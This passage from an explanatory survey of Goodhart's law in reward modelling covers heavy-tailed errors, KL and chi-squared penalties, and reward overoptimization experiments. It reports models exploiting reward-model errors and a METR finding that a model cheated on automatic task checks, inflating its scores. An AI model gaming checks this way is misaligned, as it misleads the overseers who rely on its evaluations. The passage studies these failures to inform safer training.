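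If the errors are independent of true value, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold cannot fall below the population average. A better candidate needs a smaller error to pass, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the average falls without limit as the threshold rises, but in that example the errors depend on the true value.

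Their plots use true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with power-law errors so small that the overall correlation between score and true value exceeds 0.99999. As the score threshold rises, the average true value above it climbs close to 1, then drops sharply and ends near 0.5, where it started. The correlation among these top scorers starts near 1, becomes negative and then rises back to zero.

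El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from such cases that, as a rough rule, the selected fraction should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, you could narrow the selection only to about the top half. To select the top 1% safely, you would need a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule is too strict for general use. It works when true values have an upper bound, because once a score exceeds that bound, any further increase must come from error. In the Student-t example above, where the correlation is 0.5, the rule would forbid any selection, but the average true value keeps rising until only the top 7% remain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a much later decline when true values and errors both follow power laws.

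They couldn't solve the case of lognormal errors and evenly spread true values. Their numerical results suggested that the average true value rises, falls and then rises again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the average must eventually return to 0.5, because lognormal errors are subexponential and the true values are bounded.

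### Why a KL penalty doesn't help

Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can stay close to the reference distribution and still exploit errors in the reward a great deal. Developers add a KL penalty partly in the hope of preventing this.

Their construction moves a small amount of probability to answers with huge scores. Choose a threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all answers that score above t to c/t, without changing their relative probabilities, and scale down the probabilities of all other answers to make room. For large t, the average score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the answers now score more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

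(c/t) · log(1/P(M > t)),

where P(M > t) is the probability under the reference model. If M is heavy-tailed, then log(1/P(M > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The divergence therefore goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in average score stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, there is no limit to the score a model can reach at almost no cost in KL divergence.

In the Student-t example, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to 0.001% also increases the average score by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, and the average true value increases by at most 0.00003. With normal errors, a model with a divergence of 0.15 nats could raise its average score by at most 1.1, of which 0.27 would be true value.

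KL divergence is a poor safeguard here because it averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. An answer that becomes a million times as likely adds only about 14 nats, multiplied by the probability that the model now gives that answer.

If the errors are normal and independent of the true value, optimizing the proxy under the penalty raises the average true value. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(M/β), up to a constant, where β is the strength of the penalty. Since the proxy score M is the true value G plus the error X, this factor splits into e^(G/β) and e^(X/β). The second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values, because X is independent of G. For a standard normal G, the average true value is 1/β, so it grows as the penalty weakens.

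The heavy-tail result proves that bad policies with tiny divergences exist but not that training will find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They expect that with a fixed β, the average score and the divergence would more likely both grow, and true value might grow too. They worry more about training setups that adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, because this limits the average true value but not the score.

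They tested such a setup on Pythia 1B, a small language model. They treated a reward model's output as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the answer. The target divergence was 0.5. Midway through training, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later, its answers were mostly that word, and the proxy score passed a billion. This shows that ordinary training can exploit a heavy-tailed error that someone has deliberately added. In this test, though, the error wasn't independent of true value, because the answers with the highest errors were also terrible.

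Capping the score would have prevented this outcome, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But a cap can be harmful where extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the system has no incentive to make a huge gain larger or a huge loss smaller.

### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

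Nobody can observe the error without knowing the true value, so Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of the scores. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors very probably are too, because heavy-tailed errors could produce light-tailed scores only if a heavy tail in the true values cancelled them out.

The tests covered two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a stronger one called Starling with 7 billion. The most relevant test used 16,000 short texts by Llama 7B-chat, a chat model that could plausibly serve as a starting point for training. Starling's scores for these texts looked approximately normal, and an estimator that settles on a steady value when the tail follows a power law did not settle. The smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens were also approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous because one outlier could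 indicate a heavy tail.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama's probability of producing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. Keeping only high-scoring texts would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

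These results are evidence against heavy tails in those two reward models, but they can't rule them out. We can use a sample of 16,000 texts to study events down to a probability of roughly 1 in 16,000, and keeping only the best text corresponds to a divergence of about 8.7 nats. OpenAI's training runs typically reached a larger divergence before the true objective began to fall. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

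Later evidence is similar for ordinary text and more worrying for attacks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that common open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They then trained a small language model to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that needn't make sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a right tail clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. The attacked model's score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model not used in the training rose and then fell.

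This experiment doesn't show that the theorems' conditions hold. A tail can be heavier than a normal distribution's and still be light, as the exponential distribution's is. The conditions also apply to the reference distribution, but Zhang and colleagues measured the scores of a model that was already exploiting the reward. Their result still suggests that a sample of ordinary answers can miss the region with the largest errors.

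Whether a score is heavy-tailed also depends on its scale. For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n would pick the same answers. But it does affect training on the average score, because one answer with an enormous score can now outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. A heavy-tailed score is therefore a warning about training in particular. How far the ranking can be trusted depends on how the errors compare with the true values when both are on the same scale.

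### A penalty that does limit the damage

A different penalty closes the loophole that the KL penalty leaves open. The chi-squared divergence of a new distribution P from a reference distribution Q is

χ² = Σ (P − Q)²/Q,

with the sum over all possible answers. It charges for the ratio P/Q itself, not for its logarithm, so it becomes very large when a model makes extremely rare answers much more common.

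If the error has a finite variance σ² under the reference distribution, this divergence limits how much the average error can rise. Let μ be the average error under Q. The probabilities in P and in Q both sum to 1, so subtracting μ from every error makes no difference to the change in the average:

average of X under P − average of X under Q = Σ (P − Q)(X − μ).

Write each term as a product of two factors, √Q · (X − μ) and (P − Q)/√Q. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of such products is at most the square root of the sum of the first factors squared, times the square root of the sum of the second factors squared:

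Σ (P − Q)(X − μ) ≤ √(Σ Q(X − μ)²) · √(Σ (P − Q)²/Q) = σ√χ².

Since G = M − X, it follows that

gain in average true value ≥ gain in average score − σ√χ².

This holds for heavy-tailed errors too, provided their variance is finite, and it doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a version that needs only the correlation r between score and true value under the reference distribution. With each gain in standard deviations of its own quantity, it is

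gain in G ≥ (1/r) · (gain in M − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Their version also works if M and G are on different scales. The two bounds are identical when the errors are independent of true value.

The policies that the KL penalty allowed have large chi-squared divergences. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 91,000. For scores above a million, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises to about 91 million. In general, the construction has a chi-squared divergence of about c²/(t² · P(M > t)). This goes to infinity as t grows whenever the variance is finite, because t² · P(M > t) then goes to zero.

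The guarantee is rather weak, though. Among the candidates that score above 10 in the Student-t example, the average error is about 14.6, but the bound allows it to be as high as 51. The bound therefore guarantees only that true value falls by no more than 37, when it actually rises by 0.30. Laidlaw and colleagues show that at a correlation of 0.5, the guaranteed gain can never exceed 0.27√χ² standard deviations. For any correlation between 0 and 1, they also construct cases in which some policy improves both score and true value but the bound guarantees no improvement. If training raises the bound above zero, the true value must have improved. Otherwise, the safe course is to keep the reference model.

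A chi-squared penalty can also be too weak. Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy for a given limit on the divergence. This policy gives no weight to answers that score below a cutoff and weights each answer above it by how far its score exceeds the cutoff. In the Student-t example, the average true value is 0.82 with a cutoff of 1, 0.81 with a cutoff of 2 and only 0.20 with a cutoff of 10. Weakening the penalty raises the cutoff, so the average true value still returns to zero eventually. The penalty only prevents this from happening while the divergence is close to zero. Choosing how strong to make the penalty still requires some idea of how large the errors are.

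The chi-squared penalty also discourages rare excellent answers as strongly as equally rare errors. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a billion tries, a model that gives it 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence from the reference of about 100,000. The penalty therefore makes most sense when the reference model already gives good answers fairly often.

In experiments, chi-squared divergence has had a modest advantage over KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37 on the larger reward model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the median was 16.81 for KL divergence and 16.94 for chi-squared divergence, a difference smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). In their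 other simulations, chi-squared usually did at least as well as KL divergence, but not always, with one version of the traffic simulation among the exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues report a clearer difference for rewards they made heavy-tailed. They used Rényi divergences as penalties. This family includes KL divergence as order 1 and log(1 + χ²) as order 2. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under orders 2 to 10. However, they used a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty overall.

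Zhang and colleagues' theorem for Rényi penalties limits how far the proxy score can rise above the reference model's average. It requires tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, up to constants. This excludes Student-t errors, which the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers if they have more than 2 degrees of freedom. Zhang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can raise the proxy score only by about (log n)^(1/θ), and they conclude that it avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But the true value can still fall when the rise in the proxy score is limited. In the simulations by Kwa and colleagues, the proxy score of the best-of-n winner could rise only slowly with n, and its true value still fell back toward the average.

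## The case that errors depend on what is being optimized

Most theorems about the tails of the error assume that the error is independent of the true value. Proponents of a third view think this assumption leaves out the main reason proxies fail. A proxy score depends on features of a candidate, such as an answer's length or how confident it sounds. Optimizing the score pushes those features beyond their usual range, and the error grows with them. If so, a proxy can fail even when its errors have light tails, and its accuracy on ordinary candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on optimized ones.

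### Noise that affects only mediocre candidates

Kwa and colleagues point out that independence is hard to replace with a weaker assumption. It is not enough for the errors to average zero at every true value, so that the proxy favours neither good candidates nor bad ones. In their counterexample, the true value G is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if G lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The proxy is therefore noisy for mediocre candidates and perfect for very good and very bad ones.

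A candidate worth 3 always scores 3, while a candidate worth 0 scores above 4 2.3% of the time. Only about 1 candidate in 32,000 is worth more than 4, so 99.8% of the candidates that score above 4 are mediocre ones with a large positive error. The table compares this proxy with one that has the same noise for every candidate.

| Candidates kept | Average G, noise only for mediocre candidates | Average G, same noise for all |
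|---|---|---|
| M above 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| M above 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| M above 3 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| M above 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| M above 6 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| M above 10 | 0.57 | 2.09 |

The proxy with less noise overall is better under mild selection but much worse under strict selection. The average value of the candidates it selects recovers slowly at very high thresholds, because the better candidates within the mediocre group need smaller errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of this average as 0, but it is 1. Their point still holds, because about 16% of the original candidates are worth more than 1 and strict selection almost never picks them.

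Someone who selects on a score instead needs the errors to average zero at every score. The average true value at each score then equals the score, so a higher score means a higher expected true value, however heavy the tails are. But the condition holds for a particular population of candidates, and training can change that population.

### Dependence can be harmless or very harmful

Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi study two cases of dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is then approximately

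m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Suppose the true value has variance 4 and the error has variance 1. If they are independent, the candidates kept are worth about 0.8 times the threshold on average. If their covariance is 1, the figure falls to about 0.71, because good candidates tend to get errors that raise their scores, and error accounts for more of a high score. If their covariance is −1.5, the figure rises to 1.25. The proxy then underrates good candidates, so one that still scores highly is usually even better than its score.

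Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, but the formula requires only a + c > 0, which means that the score and the true value are positively correlated. So under joint normality, if a proxy correlates positively with the goal, selecting harder on it keeps raising the expected true value, even if the proxy's errors depend on the true value.

In the other case, selecting for high scores fails severely. The true value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, the error follows a power law, and the worst candidates tend to get the largest errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.01, and those that score above 100 average about 0.0001. Errors independent of the true value could not bring these averages below 1, the average for the whole population.

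When the error has a lighter tail, the average true value falls faster as the score rises. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, the average true value above a score of 10 is only about 0.001. In this model, a candidate gets a huge error only if its true value is tiny, and the rarer huge errors are, the smaller the true value must be to produce one. Majka and El-Mhamdi assumed this relation, so the example shows how bad the effect of dependence can be, but not how common such cases are.

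They also conclude more generally that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the true value and the error have light tails. Kwa and colleagues' counterexample contradicts this, since both have light tails and selection still returns mediocre candidates. Joint normality is a much stronger assumption than light tails. Under it, the average error changes linearly with the score, so a relation that is favourable in the middle of the scale stays favourable at the top.

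### The rise and fall that OpenAI measured

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing under optimization come from experiments that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022 on models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed a true objective they could compute easily, so they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

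They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gain erodes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). It returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For example, if the peak came at 3 nats (n ≈ 54), the whole gain would be gone at 12 nats (n ≈ 440,000).

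For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It falls back to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in reinforcement learning, so their peaks came later and were higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted with n up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

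Some of their other findings also matter to anyone who has to decide when to stop:

- Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a safe divergence for one method isn't a safe divergence for the other.
- A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy score and gold score was about the same.
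- A KL penalty in training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, so these experiments cannot detect any failure it shares with the smaller models. Gao and colleagues mention that reward models may be very similar to one another, which could make the synthetic setup misleading.

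Earlier researchers had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could produce. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The logarithm itself fitted almost as well in some tests, but the number of comparisons and its square root both fitted far worse.

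Their theoretical model gives a reason for such slow growth. If N comparisons cover at most 2N answers, and a share p of these are relevant to a new question, the comparisons can at best help to find the best of about 2pN answers. When true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain is therefore at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pN)).

With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. A second limit is σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

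In this theory, the gain levels off and never falls. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is achievable using a proxy that assigns each answer its average true value given the comparisons, so the proxy's errors average zero at every score. A trained reward model lacks this property. It extrapolates from its training answers, and optimization favours answers whose value it overestimates.

### Why the fall suggests dependence

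Gao and colleagues note that independent normal errors can't explain a falling gold score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which a relation that holds at ordinary scores breaks down at extreme ones. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn to reward length in general, and optimization will produce answers much longer than is useful.

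Errors that are independent of true value could cause a lasting fall in it only if they had heavy tails, but the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They therefore think the fall happens because error depends on true value, with the highest errors occurring in answers that have features people dislike. For example, an answer might score higher because it sounds confident, even though it is less valuable because it is made up.

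They acknowledge other possibilities. A better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. Nobody has measured the errors of OpenAI's models directly in a way that would settle this.

Another test is whether the true value falls below its starting level, which independent errors can't cause when optimization favours answers by their score alone. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment without a penalty, the true score ended well below where it started. Reinforcement learning can damage a model in other ways too, so this fall doesn't prove that errors depend on what is being optimized, but heavy tails alone don't adequately explain it.

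If errors grow as the model moves away from familiar answers, it should help to collect new human judgements along the way. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their own formula. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages, train a new reward model before each stage, and find the same α and β every time. Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

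The new reward models add βd log k to the gain by reducing the part of the loss that β describes. They don't change α, so the usual shortfall from selecting on a noisy score remains. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short.

### Features that the proxy leaves out

Dependence can also arise without randomness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the state of the world by a list of features. True value increases with each feature, but the proxy includes only some of them. Every feature uses limited resources and has a lowest possible level.

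In this model, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest level. As long as an omitted feature is above that level, lowering it frees resources that can be used to raise a feature the proxy includes, which increases the proxy score. For example, a university department that rewards staff only for the number of papers they publish will eventually get papers that are only as significant as journals require.

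Whether this is bad overall depends on how much the omitted features matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition, called compactness, under which maximizing the proxy can push true value as low as you like if an omitted feature can fall far enough. Compactness requires that, for any level of true value, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth criticizes this condition as both too weak and too strong. His example has two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. The true value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources allow any state with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true value of about 6.64. Maximizing x gives about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of about 4.25.

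Someone who starts with 3 of each therefore falls from 6 to 4.25, but someone who starts with 2 of each improves from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that maximizing the proxy leaves anyone worse off than before. That guarantee also requires the lowest level of y to be low enough.

Neth makes no assumption about the route to the maximum. If the second person first spends the spare resources, x rises to 4 while y stays at 2, and the true value reaches 6. After that, x can grow only at the expense of y. Giving up both units of y adds a quarter of a unit of x, and the true value falls to 4.25. Maximizing the proxy still beats doing nothing, but stopping when the spare resources ran out would have been far better.

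Compactness is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. You could map the true value in Neth's example onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states. The optimizer would still go to the same bad corner, but compactness would no longer hold.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level, so maximizing the proxy never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its lowest level today, and that every achievable state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they were. Actual Balance holds for the person who started with 3 of each feature, but not for the one who started with 2 of each.

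These conditions are clearer, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under that condition, losing the omitted feature would be worse than the present, so all that remains is to prove that the optimizer will give the feature up. The theorem that proves this requires every omitted feature to compete with the proxy for resources. It also describes only the end of the process, and Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy may improve matters for a long time before then.

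### Why real systems often start near a trade-off

John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* addresses both gaps with the story of Soviet nail factories. Managers judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The nails' economic value depends on their number, size and strength. Buying more machines affects that value only through the number of nails, so the number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy. But a smaller mould makes nails smaller as well as more numerous, so the number is a bad proxy for choosing a mould. Whether a measure is safe therefore depends on which decision it guides. It is safe for every decision only if everything that affects the goal does so through the measure.

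Even then, a factory with a random mould might not face a trade-off. If the mould were far too big, shrinking it would improve both the number of nails and their usefulness. Wentworth argues that real organizations rarely start from random settings. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one measure and harm none, so those changes soon happen, leaving only changes that improve one thing at the expense of another. Economists call this state Pareto optimal.

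At a Pareto optimum, any further gain in the proxy must harm something else that matters. The overall result may still improve at first. For example, a factory of perfectionists may make too few nails, so making more is worth some loss of quality. If the pressure for more nails continues, the factory passes the best balance between quantity and quality, and the true value falls.

A reply in the discussion below the essay adds that people adopt a proxy only if it already looks good. While there are spare resources, they can raise the proxy without giving up anything else, and the goal rises with it. Data from that period will show a high correlation between the two. Once the spare resources are gone, the same proxy can move against the goal, a change that can't be predicted from the earlier data.

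Wentworth's premise is plausible for a mature factory or a long-established school. It is less clear for a language model early in training, when many changes may still improve everything at once. This could be one reason the gold score in OpenAI's experiments rose for a considerable distance before falling.

### How often it happens in small simulated worlds

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They simulated many small worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. In each one, they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

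That share depends on how the researchers made the proxies and can't be applied to language models. The result still shows that the pattern can occur without an adversary or a specially designed example, although most of these imperfect proxies caused no such fall.

They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in space, and the possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. The total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a reward function corresponds to the direction in which the reward rises fastest.

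Suppose the proxy and the true reward point along unit vectors 60° apart. In the interior of the shape, a step of length 1 in the proxy's direction raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it in the direction that raises the proxy most. If this turns the path 45° away from the true reward, each step of length 1 still raises the proxy by 0.71, but the path is now at 105° to the true reward, so each step lowers the true reward by 0.26.

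If the path turned by only 20°, its angle to the true reward would be 80°, and the true reward would still rise, by 0.17 per step. In general, the true reward rises as long as the angle of the turn, φ, plus the angle between the two rewards, θ, is less than 90°. Each further turn reduces the proxy's gain per step, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as optimization continues.

After a turn by φ, the proxy rises at cos φ times its rate in the interior, and φ + θ is below 90° exactly when cos φ is greater than sin θ. So the stopping rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the interior rate. If θ is 60°, the threshold is 87% of the interior rate, so the path that turned by 45° would stop at the face and the path that turned by 20° would continue.

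The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it also lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss comes from stopping when further steps could have helped. The same 45° turn might bring the path closer to the true reward, and each step would then raise the true reward by 0.97. Someone who knows only the angle between the rewards can't tell which way the path has turned, so the rule stops in both cases.

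It also requires an upper limit on the angle, and if that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a limited number of expensive expert judgements. The distance between policies is hard to calculate in large systems. For public policy, Neth suggests a simpler approach, which is to stop optimizing the proxy and look for a better one when things are visibly getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling, but it doesn't help if the damage takes years to appear.

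### A heart drug and a cheating model

The most serious cases occur when someone acts on a predictor directly. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average follow-up of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) who took a placebo.

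Extra heartbeats did predict death, and untreated patients with fewer of them tended to live longer. But the drugs that reduced the extra beats also made the heart more vulnerable to fatal rhythm disturbances. Having few extra beats because of a drug therefore didn't indicate the same risk of death as having few without one, and no study of untreated patients could have measured the difference. Similarly, a score that works for choosing among a language model's existing answers may be less reliable once the model is trained to produce new answers that score well.

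A recent example comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

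When a model passes an automatic check by cheating, the score counts a success that didn't come from the model's ability to do the task. The size of this error depends on how the model behaves and can differ greatly between models. A model that never cheats and has a horizon of 40 hours would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol if we used the lowest estimate of Sol's horizon, and below it if we used either of the other two. More tasks of the same kind would reduce the random noise in each estimate, but the order of the two models would still depend on what counts as a success.

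## The case that ranking accuracy is the wrong test of a training reward

When you pick one answer from a list, only the order of the scores matters. Training raises the probability of some answers and lowers that of others, by amounts that also depend on how far apart the scores are and how often the model already gives each answer. Some ordering mistakes do great damage in training, others do none, and a few help. Proponents of a fourth view therefore think ranking accuracy is a poor test of a reward meant for training.

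*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods make a model more likely to give answers that score above its own average.

### Errors that hardly affect training

Shang and colleagues simplify the problem in three ways. There is only one prompt, with a finite list of possible outputs. The training algorithm uses the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates it from samples. And the policy is linear softmax, which means that each output has a logit, calculated as a weighted sum of the output's features, and the output's probability is proportional to e^logit. Training changes the weights.

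In the simplest case, no two outputs share any features. The logit of an output y then changes at the rate

π(y) · (M(y) − V),

where π(y) is the policy's current probability of giving y, M(y) is its proxy score, and V is the policy's current average proxy score.

This formula explains why two kinds of error are benign. The first is a wrong score that is still below the starting average. Suppose the average is 0, and the proxy gives −0.3 to one bad answer and −0.6 to another that is slightly less bad. The order is wrong, but training makes both answers rarer, and both stay below the average, V, because V never falls under exact gradients. The error does matter if the underrated output is the best one, and a low-scoring output can still gain probability if it shares features with high-scoring outputs.

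The second kind is a wrong score for an improbable output, whose effect is small because it is multiplied by π(y). Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either one gives nearly the same policy for a while. The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. To keep the policies within 1% of each other when the errors have size 1, those outputs can have a total starting probability of about one in a million if training lasts one unit of time, but only about 4 in 10²⁴ if it lasts five. The result therefore doesn't rule out the failures described earlier, in which long optimization finds rare answers with very large errors.

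### An error that speeds up training

Suppose a model gives the best answer 5% of the time, a mediocre answer 50% of the time and a bad answer 45% of the time, and these answers are worth 1, 0.8 and −1. The average value of its answers is 0.05 + 0.4 − 0.45 = 0. If we train it on the true values, the three logits start to change at rates of 0.05, 0.4 and −0.45. The mediocre answer's logit rises eight times as fast as the best answer's, because the mediocre answer is ten times as common and worth 80% as much.

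Soon the bad answer is rare and the model gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. The average is then close to 0.8, so the best answer is only about 0.2 above it. The best answer is also rarer than at the start, and its probability hardly grows.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a score of −1. The average score is then −0.9, and only the best answer is above it. The table shows what happens in each case, based on solving the equations numerically. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

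| Time | Share of best answer, trained on true values | Average true value | Share of best answer, mediocre answer scored −1 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.67 | 14% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.74 | 76% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 2% | 0.77 | 97% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.80 | over 99% | over 0.99 |

With the wrong score, the model gives the best answer 90% of the time after about 13 units of training. With the true values, it takes more than 500 units to reach that rate. Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial, but the benefit appears only after about 10 units. Someone who stopped training at 5 units would be much better off with the true values.

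Their main theorem compares training times as the starting probability of the best answer, π₀, shrinks. Training on the true reward takes time of at least order π₀^(−14/13), while training with the mediocre answer underrated takes at most order π₀^(−1). The difference between the two times therefore grows without limit. However, the ratio between these bounds grows slowly, increasing by a factor of only 2.9 when π₀ becomes a million times smaller.

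The result also depends on how similar the outputs are. If the mediocre and best outputs have opposing features, rewarding the mediocre one delays training even more and can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. If their features are similar, rewarding the mediocre output needn't cause a delay, and if they are extremely similar, rewarding it may be necessary for reaching the best one. A language model's decent answers often resemble its excellent ones, so underrating them could easily hurt training.

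### Errors that do harm

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, so that training leads to the bad output. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious one, giving a mediocre score to a bad but common output.

Swapping the two rewards in the example shows the effect. The middle answer now has a true value of −1, the same as the bad one, but the proxy scores it 0.8. In every pair where one answer is truly better, the proxy ranks that answer first, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But after 100 units of training, the model gives the middle answer about 99% of the time, and the average true value of its answers is −0.98.

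Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting with a verb or writing each word on a new line. One reward gave half a point per constraint, and the other gave a point only if the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the half-point reward could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but it did so in only about half of the runs and learned neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

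### Scores that are accurate but too close together

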